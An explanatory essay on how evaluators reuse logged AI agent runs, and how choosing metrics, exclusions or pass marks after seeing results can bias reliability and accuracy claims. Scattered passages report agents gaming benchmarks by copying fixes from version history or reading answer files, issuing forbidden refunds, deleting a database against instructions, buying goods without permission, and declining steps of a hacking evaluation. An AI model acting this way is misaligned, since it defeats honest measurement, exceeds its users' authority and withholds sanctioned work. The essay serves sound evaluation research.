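# Answering several questions from one set of logged AI evaluation runs

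## Evaluation logs, the claims drawn from them, and choices made after the results

In an AI evaluation, people give an AI system a series of tasks and score the results. The scores influence what developers release, what funders pay for and what companies use. Many of the systems now being tested are agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a database. Testing agents is expensive, so evaluators keep the records and use them later to study new questions.

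Reusing old records is common and useful, but it also lets an evaluator choose the question, metric or pass mark after seeing which one gives the answer they prefer. Psychologists and statisticians described this problem before anyone tested AI agents, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

### What a log records

A run is one attempt by an AI system at one task, and a log is the stored record of a run. Suppose an online shop wants to test an agent that handles returns. The shop writes 40 tasks, each with a simulated customer, an order in a test database and a correct outcome. The agent attempts every task five times, which makes 200 runs. In one task, the customer wants a refund for headphones bought 45 days ago, but the shop's policy allows refunds only within 30 days.

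The log of a run on that task begins with everything the agent received: the returns policy, the customer's first message, and the scaffold's instructions and list of tools. The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, prompts and a loop in which to act. The log then records the loop. The model writes a message or calls a tool, the tool returns an order record or an error, and the model takes its next step, until it finishes or hits a limit. The log ends with the order's final state and the grade.

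In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide logs the same way, into inputs, execution and outputs. They also recommend storing the grader's instructions and decision, because a brittle matching rule or an erratic AI judge can give clear behaviour a misleading score. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) also list metadata such as timestamps, token counts (the amount of text processed) and error codes.

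Suppose the shop's agent succeeds in 150 of the 200 runs. It passes 20 of the tasks all five times and fails each of the other 20 at least once. In 44 of the 50 failed runs, it gives up or needlessly hands the customer to a human. In the other six, it pays a refund that the policy forbids.

### Capability, reliability and readiness

Those 200 logs bear on three different claims. A capability claim is that a system can do a kind of task under stated conditions, and the 75% success rate is evidence for one. A reliability claim concerns how consistently the system does the task over repeats and small changes. The relevant evidence here is that the agent succeeded on every attempt for only half the tasks. A readiness claim is that the system is fit for a particular use, given the consequences of its failures there. The shop needs to look at the six forbidden refunds to judge readiness.

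One figure does not determine the others. A rival agent could also reach 75% by passing 30 tasks every time and failing the remaining ten every time. The shop could then send those ten kinds of request to its staff and leave the rest to the agent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy scores in general do not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random equally often, or a formatting mistake from a deleted file. Evaluators measure part of what accuracy misses with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k do.

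Each claim also needs its own link between the score and the conclusion, and Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which such links broke.

- **Capability: does the score reflect the ability?** Some coding agents found the finished fix in a project's version history and copied it, which inflated their scores. Elsewhere, errors in using tools accounted for upwards of half of the failed tasks, so the scores understated what the models could do. The shop's agent might pass the headphones task merely because it refuses every refund.
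- **Reliability: does the ability carry over to use?** Five identical repeats reveal nothing about customers who phrase the request differently or argue back. On web-browsing tests, pop-ups and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out) held agents back even as their other abilities improved.
- **Readiness: are the failures tolerable?** Some agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. Logs can show how often that happens. How much of it a business can bear is for the business to decide, and Kirgis and colleagues accordingly want deployers to set the targets for this kind of analysis.

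### Why reuse is legitimate

Using one dataset to answer three questions is not in itself a fault. Counting the refunds later does not change the 75% success rate. Reading existing logs also costs far less than running the agent again, according to Kirgis and colleagues, and it yields information that a pass or fail mark cannot convey.

Much good research starts with existing data. Mertens and Krypotos (2019), in *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data*, call analyzing such data a crucial tool for psychology. Dubois and colleagues write their guide mainly for people who already have logs. They separate the primary question that an evaluation was built to answer ("can the agent solve these tasks?") from secondary ones, such as whether the test worked as intended. In their running example, a model did unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking challenges, which looked like a lack of skill.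 They read some of the logs and found that the low score was partly due to the model declining to carry out key steps, often calling them too dangerous.

That was a real finding, and it could be made from the logs alone. But a disappointing score prompted the search, and people might not have looked as hard if the score had met expectations.

### Forking paths

Suppose the shop had a pass mark of 80% in mind. The agent scores 75%, so the evaluator reads the failed runs and finds four tasks with ambiguous instructions, on which the agent succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs. Ambiguity is a fair reason to drop a task. Without those four tasks, the agent succeeded in 147 of 180 runs, or 82%, and it passes.

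Every step is defensible, and the evaluator calculated only one corrected score. But if the agent had scored 82% at first, the evaluator would probably not have looked for bad tasks, including any that the agent passed by luck. Checking tasks only after a disappointing score, and checking only the failed ones, pushes scores upwards.

The statisticians Gelman and Loken (2013) named this problem in *The garden of forking paths*, which compares four procedures. Here, y is the data, T is the test a researcher applies, and φ is the set of choices that go into the test, about which cases to exclude, which measure to use, and which groups to compare.

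- T(y): a single test that leaves nothing to choose.
- T(y; φ): a single test, with the choices fixed in advance.
- T(y; φ(y)): a single test, with choices that depend on the data.
- T(y; φ₁), …, T(y; φ_J): many tests, of which the researcher reports the best. This is "fishing".

Gelman and Loken think that most researchers who know they did not fish for results still ran a single test whose details depended on the data. These researchers tend to conclude that they fixed their choices in advance. Forking paths are the many defensible choices that would have gone differently if the data had been different. Researchers can make these choices without cheating or even noticing them.

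The unused paths matter because a p-value depends on what the researcher would have done with other datasets. It is the probability, across all the datasets that might have turned up, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect.

Gelman and Loken imagine a study of how Democrats' and Republicans' scores on a short mathematics test depend on whether its questions concern health care or the military. The researcher expects context to matter. An effect only among men would fit this hypothesis, since men might be more ideological, but so would an effect only among women, who might be more sensitive to context. The researcher can also include or exclude independents. One hypothesis, stated honestly in advance, can therefore be tested in a great many ways.

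Gelman and Loken use two studies of the menstrual cycle, published in the same psychology journal in 2013, to argue against the common defence that standard practice dictated the analysis. Beall and Tracy studied the colour of women's clothes and compared days 6–14 of the cycle with all other days. They reported a statistically significant effect across women in general. Durante and colleagues studied voting intentions and compared days 7–14 with days 17–25, leaving out the rest. They reported a statistically significant difference between single and married women. The two studies show that standard practice left room to switch methods, though they don't prove that either team would have done so if its data had looked different, which nobody can observe directly.

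Gelman and Loken argue that researchers can no longer cite a p-value as evidence if the data guided their analysis. They sympathise with another, harder-to-dismiss defence of such an analysis, which is that a paper should report what its authors found.

P-hacking is related to forking paths but is more active. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, define it as any measure that a researcher applies to turn a non-significant p-value into a significant one. A researcher may deliberately try one analysis after another and report the one that gives a significant result, but Stefan and Schönbrodt stress that people also do this without understanding the consequences. They distinguish p-hacking from HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known"), in which the researcher changes the hypothesis to fit the results instead of changing the analysis to support the original hypothesis.

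AI evaluations often report no p-value, but they are still open to fishing. Stefan and Schönbrodt note that fishing can occur wherever success depends on getting a number past an arbitrary threshold. A pass mark is such a threshold. Here, "post-hoc framing" means choosing the question, metric or threshold after seeing the results and presenting that choice as if it had been planned.

### How fast false positives accumulate

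A false positive is a significant result where no real effect exists. By convention researchers accept a 5% chance of one per test. If there is no effect, a single test avoids a false positive with probability 0.95, and m independent tests all avoid one with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself m times. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

1 − 0.95^m

| Independent tests (m) | Chance of at least one false positive |
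|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but metrics from one set of logs rarely are. The shop's success rate and its count of tasks passed five times out of five come from the same 200 grades. When one is high by luck, the other probably is too, so testing the second adds little risk of a false positive. If the two metrics always moved together, the second would add none. In simulations reported in *Problems in using p-curve analysis and text-mining* (Bishop and Thompson, 2016), the false-positive rate fell from around 40% with unrelated measures to around 12% with measures correlated at 0.8 (a correlation of 1 means that they always move together). That is still more than double the nominal 5%.

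Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured how often everyday research choices produce false positives. They generated random data with no real effect, starting from two groups of 20 observations, and repeated each scenario 15,000 times. A repetition counted as a false positive if any of the permitted analyses was significant at the 5% level.

| What the researcher may choose | False positives |
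|---|---|
| Either of two outcome measures (correlated at 0.5), or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 observations per group after a first look | 7.7% |
| Whether to control for gender, or test for an interaction with it | 11.7% |
| Which of three experimental conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| Outcome measure and sample size | 14.4% |
| Outcome measure, sample size and gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

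None of the four choices looks alarming alone, but together they are worse than the separate figures suggest. The researcher can combine any outcome measure with any sample size, treatment of gender and set of conditions, which multiplies the number of possible analyses.

To show that this can happen with real participants, Simmons and colleagues had 20 students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track. After adjusting for the age of each student's father, they found that the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger (p = .040), though a song cannot change anyone's age. They attribute such results to ambiguity combined with the wish for a result, rather than to malice. In roughly 30 psychology papers, they found "too fast" reactions defined as those under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, among other rules. Researchers have similar room for choice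 when they decide which runs of an AI agent "malfunctioned".

The 60.7% rate applies to someone who exploits every combination, which not everyone does. Stefan and Schönbrodt simulated researchers who try one trick after another and found that later tricks added less to the rate. Excluding outliers raised the rate to 15% when used alone, but added only 3.5 percentage points when used last, after other tricks.

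More data doesn't solve the problem either. Gelman and Loken say that multiple comparisons would matter little given large real differences, large samples and precise measurement. The large real differences are essential, because Stefan and Schönbrodt found that bigger samples rarely protect against p-hacking when no effect exists. An evaluator with thousands of runs is safer when one agent is much better than another, but not when the two are equally good.

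Experiments on AI add choices of their own, and trying different options takes little effort. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested language models for anchoring, the pull that an arbitrary number exerts on a later estimate. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive across 2,430 versions of the experiment, which differed in model, prompt, question, treatment of outliers and other choices. Researchers make most of those choices before the runs, but an evaluator who already has the logs can still change the exclusions, the metric, the subset of tasks and the pass mark.

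### Preregistration

The usual remedy is preregistration, which means fixing a time-stamped plan of questions, metrics and decision rules before seeing the results. In Gelman and Loken's notation, it commits the researcher to T(y; φ), a test of the data y with the analysis choices φ set in advance. Vaccaro's definition sets the deadline before data collection, while Mertens and Krypotos set it before anyone inspects the data. This difference matters for evaluation logs because a log can sit unread for months. A plan need not involve p-values, as Vaccaro points out; it can fix an evaluation metric or a decision threshold.

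Preregistration separates confirmatory analysis, which tests a claim by a method fixed in advance, from exploratory analysis, which searches the data for new claims. Stating a hypothesis early is not enough to make a test confirmatory, because the same hypothesis can be tested with many different analyses, as the mathematics example showed.

Exploratory analysis is valuable in its own right. Gelman and Loken say that they could never have formulated the most important hypotheses in their own research ahead of time, and that registering a plan for public data they already know well would be close to meaningless. Where new data are easy to get, they favour exploring first and then repeating the study under a fixed plan. They cite Nosek, Spies and Motyl, who found a large, significant link between political attitudes and perceptual judgment and repeated the experiment before publishing. Nosek,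 Spies and Motyl estimated that the repeat had a better than 99% chance of detecting the effect, but its result was not significant (p = .59).

For the correction to be confirmatory, the shop would have needed to write a rule for it before anyone saw a grade. The rule could have been that two people check all 40 tasks for ambiguity and drop any that both reject. The score after those exclusions would count as a test of the 80% mark, whether or not it reached 80%. If nobody had planned to look for forbidden refunds, the six found are an exploratory finding. The shop should still act on them, but it should count such refunds again in a fresh set of runs before it quotes a rate.

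## Accuracy and reliability from the same repeated runs

When evaluators run each task several times, they can calculate an accuracy score and several reliability scores from the same grades. Those scores can rank the same agents in opposite orders. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks five times. Agent A succeeds in all five runs on six tasks and never succeeds on the other four. Agent B succeeds in three of the five runs on every task. Both agents succeed in 30 of their 50 runs.

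| Metric | Agent A | Agent B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | Tie |
| pass@5 | 60% | 100% | B |
| pass^5 | 60% | 0% | A |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 | A |

A task counts toward pass@5 if at least one of its five runs succeeded, and toward pass^5 only if all five did. Outcome consistency is the average, over tasks, of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if every run ended the same way and 0 if the runs split evenly. Each of agent B's tasks scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. Agent A's outcome consistency is 1 because the runs of each task all ended the same way, including those of the four tasks it always fails.

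The right metric depends on how the agent will be used. A programmer who asks for five attempts at a bug fix and keeps whichever one passes the tests should prefer agent B. A company whose agent acts without anyone checking it should prefer agent A, whose failures are predictable. Because either metric can be justified, an evaluator who chooses one after seeing the grades can decide which agent ranks first.

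### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Evaluators often want these figures for fewer attempts than they ran. Suppose a task has n runs, of which c succeeded. The estimate comes from imagining every possible way to draw k of the n runs and counting the draws that qualify:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The evaluator then averages the result over the tasks. Agent B succeeds in three of its five runs on each task, and five runs make ten possible pairs. Nine of those pairs include at least one success and three consist of two successes, so pass@2 is 90% and pass^2 is 30%.

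Raising the observed success rate to the power k overstates pass^k on average. For agent B, this method would put pass^2 at 0.6², or 36%. The bias arises because squaring an overestimate of the rate adds more than squaring an equally large underestimate takes away. For the same reason, the matching method for pass@k understates it. Counting draws avoids the bias if the runs are independent, but it cannot go beyond k = n. At k = n it is also very coarse, because each task's estimate is either 0% or 100%. For example, an agent with a true 60% chance of success on a task would succeed five times in a row about 8% of the time, but agent B's pass^5 estimate is 0%.

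The evaluator also has to choose k, and that choice alone can determine which agent ranks first. Suppose agent C succeeds in four of five runs on every task, so its accuracy is 80%.

| k | pass^k, agent A | pass^k, agent C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 60% | 0% |

Agent C wins on single attempts, and agent A wins once the standard is three successes in a row.

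Real agents fall between these extremes. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cites results from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, where agents that succeed in 60% of single attempts may be consistent over several trials only 25% of the time. An agent like A would have stayed at 60% over any number of trials, while one with a 60% chance on every task would have dropped to 22% after three.

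### Measuring reliability in four ways

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran a much broader study of this kind. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, calculations and reading files. In the airline tasks, the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database, and it succeeds if the database ends in the correct state. The group used only the 26 airline tasks that other researchers had verified after finding errors in the rest. They ran every task five times, for a total of 955 runs per model, not counting the tests with altered conditions.

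In engineering, reliability usually means the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under set conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet fit AI agents, because there is no agreed definition of failure, no fixed mix of tasks and no fixed operating environment. They instead derived twelve metrics from four concerns that recur in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

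| Dimension | Metrics | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar use of time and money | The original runs |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation; severity of violations | The original runs, read by an AI judge |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score | The original runs, plus a question about confidence after each task |
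| Robustness | Accuracy with injected faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions | New runs |

Six of the metrics therefore need only logs of repeated runs. To compare the order of actions, for example, an evaluator counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of actions into another's, then divides by the length of the longer list. Princeton's *Methodology* page, which accompanies the study, limits comparisons of actions to successful runs because failed runs may differ for unrelated reasons.

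The three predictability metrics also require the agent's confidence in each answer, so the researchers asked it after each task for a rating from 0 to 100. Calibration measures whether, for example, tasks with 80% confidence succeed about 80% of the time. Discrimination is the chance that a successful task received a higher confidence rating than a failed one. The Brier score combines the two and equals one minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An evaluator whose old logs lack these ratings could ask the same model for them later, if it is still available.

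Measuring robustness always requires new runs, because a log cannot show how the agent would have responded to a different request. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each instruction in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They also gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, such as a time-out or a server error, and let the agent retry. In a separate set of runs, they renamed data fields and changed formats, so that "14:00:00" might become "2:00 PM". Each robustness score is the accuracy under the altered conditions divided by the original accuracy, capped at 1.

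Accuracy climbed steadily over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Agents tended to choose similar actions in each run but take them in a different order.

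Results on the other dimensions were mixed. Most models handled injected faults and changed formats well, but rewording the instructions sharply reduced several models' accuracy on GAIA. Recent models were better at estimating their overall success rate (calibration). Their ability to predict which tasks they would fail (discrimination) improved on the airline tasks but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. The most common safety violations on the airline tasks were wrong charges and refunds.

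Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in reliability as much as A and B do if that accuracy is below 100%, so reliability is more than a by-product of capability. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the group publishes its scores, the top-ranked agent also depends on the metric. Four agents each come first on at least one of six measures.

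| Measure | Best score | Accuracy of the agent with that score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.87 | 74.6% |
| Consistency | 0.84 | 79.0% |
| Predictability | 0.84 | 74.6% |
| Robustness | 0.99 | 50.3% |
| Safety | 1.00 | 80.0% |

The vendor of any of those four agents could truthfully advertise a first-place result. The most robust agent gets barely half of its tasks right, but its accuracy hardly falls when conditions change.

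### How the scoring choices affect the findings

#### Equal weights

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that other uses may call for different weights, and advise practitioners to look at the individual metrics that matter to them. The weights also affect the main finding. Across the 15 agents, predictability ranges from 0.43 to 0.84, but robustness ranges only from 0.84 to 0.99. Because robustness starts near its maximum, it has little room to improve, and including it in the average makes progress look slower. Accuracy has more room to improve, since it ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%.

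The gains in predictability are hard to interpret because the Brier score depends on accuracy, although the researchers wanted their metrics to be independent of it. An agent that reported 95% confidence after every task would score 0.25 if it were right 16.7% of the time and 0.82 if it were right 80%, without getting any better at recognizing its own mistakes. The consistency scores, which range from 0.69 to 0.84, are better evidence that reliability has lagged behind accuracy.

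#### Safety kept apart

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. They argue that an agent that causes catastrophic harm in 1% of cases should not get a high safety score merely because the harm is rare. But their own safety score would give this agent 0.99. The score multiplies the share of tasks with violations (here 0.01) by the average severity of those violations (here 1, the maximum) and subtracts the result from 1. The online shop's agent, which paid six forbidden refunds in 200 runs, would score 0.985 if a judge rated each refund as medium severity (0.5). The number of violations and their severity are more informative than the combined score.

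The judge is another source of error. GPT-4o read the logs and rated the violations, and Rabanser and colleagues list this reliance on an AI judge as a limitation of the study.

#### Temperature zero

Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. The researchers set it to zero where they could, so that remaining differences between runs would come from other causes, such as rounding in parallel calculations or the load on the provider's servers. They caution that this may overestimate reliability for agents that work best at a higher temperature. Users can't change the temperature of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so the researchers left these models at their default settings. This makes their consistency harder to compare with that of other models.

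#### The corrected consistency formula

The preprint calculated outcome consistency incorrectly. For each task, it divided the variance of the five grades by p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of runs that passed, and subtracted the result from 1. The variance of a set of passes and fails is exactly p(1 − p), but the researchers used the sample variance, which estimates the variance of a wider population and is 5/4 as large for five runs. Any task with mixed results therefore scored 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the software raised to 0, so a task with four successes in five got the same score as one with three.

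As a result, the metric was the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. In March 2026, Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* page listed a score of 0.423 on the airline tasks (11 of 26), and its *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page listed 0.538 (14 of 26). Four readers independently noticed the mistake. The corrected formula, (2p − 1)², gives 0.36 to a task with four successes in five runs and 0.04 to a task with three.

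Although the researchers made this change after seeing the results, it is easy to defend because their methodology page had already described a score that falls to 0 when outcomes vary as much as possible. The correction made the calculation match that description. The researchers also explained the error publicly. According to *New Paper*, the post that announced the preprint, outcome consistency ranged from 30% to 75%. The corrected scores on the tracker range from 0.55 to 0.87, but the set of models and parts of the test software also changed.

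The effect on the overall score was limited because outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of it. The final paper still describes outcome consistency as the most challenging consistency metric, but that claim looks weaker now that nine of the 15 agents score higher on outcome consistency than on keeping their actions in the same order.

The corrected metric also depends on accuracy in a way that the original was meant to avoid. An agent with overall accuracy a cannot score below (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0.04 at 60% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.81 at 95%, so an agent that becomes accurate enough will look consistent too. The minimum is equally high for agents that nearly always fail. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* pages give these results for the airline tasks:

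| Model | Accuracy | Lowest possible consistency | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.35 | 0.83 |

A consistency score means little without the model's accuracy. GPT-5.5 succeeds almost four times as often as Claude 3 Haiku, but their consistency scores are close because Claude 3 Haiku fails most tasks on every run.

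The accuracy figures in this table also fit three runs per task better than the five in the study's protocol. They correspond to 16, 47 and 62 successes in 78 runs, and no whole number of successes in 130 runs would round to any of them. The number of runs matters because a few runs often agree by luck. An agent that randomly succeeds on each task half the time has a long-run consistency of 0, but it would score 0.20 on average from five runs and 0.33 from three. Evaluators should compare these scores only between agents that had the same number of runs per task.

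#### Smaller choices and later fixes

The methodology page defines the consistency of costs using all runs, but the final paper defines it using only successful ones. An agent that sometimes gives up early would look less consistent if all runs were counted.

The group also found that agents could access GAIA's answers. A folder the agent could open contained a file with the correct answer, and file paths revealed the name of the benchmark. Agents often went straight to a copy of the benchmark online. The group closed these routes before publishing the final version. It also added a missing software component whose absence, rather than any fault in the model, had made agents consistently fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet.

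Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have given early warning of three real failures. Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's database in 2025 despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator bought groceries without permission, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. The researchers chose suitable metrics from their set of twelve after each failure had happened, and they did not test those systems. The examples help explain the metrics but are not evidence that the metrics predict failures.

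### Accuracy on these questions or on questions like them

The margin of error around an accuracy score depends on what the score is supposed to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), distinguishes two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the particular questions in a benchmark, while generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions.

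The best estimate of both can be the same number, but the uncertainty differs. For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, and chance enters only because the system might answer differently on another run. For generalised accuracy, the choice of questions is a matter of chance too. Let T be the number of tasks and n the number of runs per task. Let w be the average of p(1 − p), the variation within tasks, and let b be the variance of p from one task to another. Then, for independent runs:

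Variance of the benchmark accuracy estimate = w / (T × n)

Variance of the generalised accuracy estimate = b / T + w / (T × n)

Agents A and B are opposite extremes. All of agent A's variation is between tasks (b = 0.24, w = 0), and all of agent B's is within them (b = 0, w = 0.24). A 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the square root of the variance. If the observed success rates are taken as the true ones, the margins are:

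| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these ten tasks | 60% ± 0 points | 60% ± 14 points |
| Accuracy on tasks like them | 60% ± 30 points | 60% ± 14 points |

Running the same ten tasks again would give agent A the same score, but ten new tasks might include as few as four that it can do, or as many as eight. Doubling the number of tasks would cut the 30-point margin to 21 points, while doubling the number of runs per task would not reduce it. Evaluators who want to generalise should therefore add tasks rather than runs, unless the agent's results vary a lot from run to run.

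Many evaluators use a simpler formula, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, explains that this gives a valid margin for generalised accuracy but too wide a margin for benchmark accuracy, because it counts differences in question difficulty as luck. It also notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. An evaluator who doesn't say in advance which accuracy they are measuring can therefore choose whether to report a significant difference.

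Readers often want generalised accuracy, but estimating it requires assuming that the questions represent some larger set. Benchmark writers rarely draw questions at random from a defined population, so what counts as "similar" is partly a judgement. A narrow margin of error does not mean that the agent's tasks resemble the work a company has in mind.

#### Mixed models

Keller and colleagues recommend generalised linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, the probability p that a system answers a question correctly depends on the system's ability, a, and the question's difficulty, d:

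log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

A system with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 2. The model is "mixed" because it treats each system's ability as a fixed unknown and the question difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. The evaluator estimates the abilities and the shape of the curve together from all the answers. A system's generalised accuracy is its chance of success averaged over the whole curve.

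The NIST team tried this on 22 models and three sets of questions, GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The mixed models gave estimates of generalised accuracy similar to those from plain averages, but with narrower margins of error. The added precision depends on further assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data. The simple version above, for example, assumes that a question is equally difficult for every system, which would be wrong if one system were weak only in chemistry. The three sets are all question-and-answer tests, so the study doesn't show how well the method works for agents tested on a few dozen long tasks.

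Mixed models can also reveal problems with the questions. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the models found each question. Humans and models may find different questions difficult, or the labels may be wrong.

The same analysis separates variation between repeated answers to the same question from variation between questions. A group of models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard. One part contains word problems about small tables, and the other asks whether an argument is logically valid. Models answered each table problem more consistently than each logic problem, but the table problems varied more in difficulty, with some much harder than others. The table results are closer to agent A's pattern and the logic results to agent B's, but the 83% average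 does not show this difference.

### How many runs a reliability claim needs

None of this is possible with one run per task. Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the same group as the reliability study, urged NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement of agent evaluation. NIST's draft treated the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment also said evaluators should not present single-run results as proof of a reliable capability.

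Five runs are enough to reveal serious inconsistency, but they cannot establish high reliability. If an agent fails a task with probability f, its chance of succeeding n times in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for f gives the highest failure rate consistent with n straight successes at 95% confidence. After five straight successes, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%.

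The same formula shows how many runs without a single failure an evaluator needs to support a given success rate:

| Success rate to support | Runs needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Pooling runs from different tasks gives a tighter limit on the failure rate, but only for the average across tasks. Suppose an agent succeeded in all 130 runs on the 26 airline tasks. At 95% confidence, its average failure rate on those tasks would be below about 2.3%, but its failure rate on any one task could still be as high as 45%. If the 26 tasks were a random sample of similar tasks, the agent could still always fail on up to 11% of such tasks.

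Choosing tasks after seeing the grades makes a small number of runs even less reliable as evidence. The online shop's agent passed 20 of its 40 tasks five times out of five, and the shop might decide to use it for only those 20. But an agent with an 80% chance of success on every task would also pass about 13 of 40 tasks five times out of five. Some of the shop's 20 tasks probably have perfect records because of luck. The shop would need to run the 20 tasks again to find out which, and supporting a 99% success rate for each task separately would take at least 5,980 runs in total.

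Evaluators must also fix the number of runs in advance. An evaluator who allows for one failure needs 473 runs to support a 99% success rate. An evaluator might instead plan 299 runs, see one failure, and then add 174 more to reach 473. The 299-run and 473-run tests each have a 5% risk of approving an agent whose true success rate is only 99%, but using the second test after the agent fails the first raises the overall risk to about 7.6%.

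These calculations assume that runs are independent and that conditions stay the same. If a provider updates the model, the earlier runs came from a system that is no longer in use.

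## Re-reading logs after the scores are known

The online shop's evaluator dropped four ambiguous tasks after seeing a disappointing score. Kirgis and colleagues made a similar correction on a larger scale for the airline part of τ-bench. They ran 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, five times on each of the 50 tasks.

### Removing half of the tasks

Kirgis and colleagues judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be faulty.

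| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key conflicts with the airline's policy | 9 | The key cancels a booking although the customer has no reason that the policy accepts |
| Ambiguous instructions to the simulated customer | 8 | The customer wants to cancel a reservation, but the instructions don't specify which one |
| Database or grading error | 8 | A passenger's date of birth differs between the answer key and the database |

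To find candidates, the researchers looked for tasks on which agents succeeded less than 5% of the time and tasks on which the more capable agents failed unusually often. They used these cases to write a rubric, a set of rules for labelling a run. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then applied the rubric to the logs, with access to the policy and the answer key, and the researchers checked the results themselves.

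Without the 25 tasks, the agents' average pass^5 (the share of tasks passed in all five attempts) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the original test had shown only about half of what the agents could do.

However, the average number of tasks passed hardly changed. 20.8% of 50 tasks is 10.4 tasks, and 40.0% of 25 tasks is 10. The average agent had a perfect record on only 0.4 tasks among the 25 removed, so the score nearly doubled because the number of tasks halved. No choice of 25 tasks to remove could have raised the average above 41.6%.

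We would expect this increase if the removed tasks were nearly impossible to pass as written, but dropping the hardest half of a sound test would have raised the score just as much. The size of the increase is therefore not evidence for the higher figure, which depends on the evidence about each task.

### A search that starts from failures

Under the rubric, the judge first checks whether the run failed. If the run passed, the judge labels it "no match" and stops. The search can therefore find an answer key that fails correct behaviour, but it can find one that passes incorrect behaviour only if the same task also produced failures.

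For example, suppose a test has 80 sound tasks and an agent passes 48 of them, or 60%. Another ten tasks have answer keys that mark every answer wrong, and ten more have keys that mark every answer right.

| Tasks counted | Passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 58 | 58% |
| Without the ten that always fail | 58 of 90 | 64% |
| Without all 20 faulty tasks | 48 of 80 | 60% |

The two types of fault almost cancel out, so removing only those that lower the score makes the estimate worse. The same could happen on the airline tasks. If two of the 25 remaining tasks wrongly passed every agent on every run, removing them would reduce the average pass^5 from 40% to about 35%.

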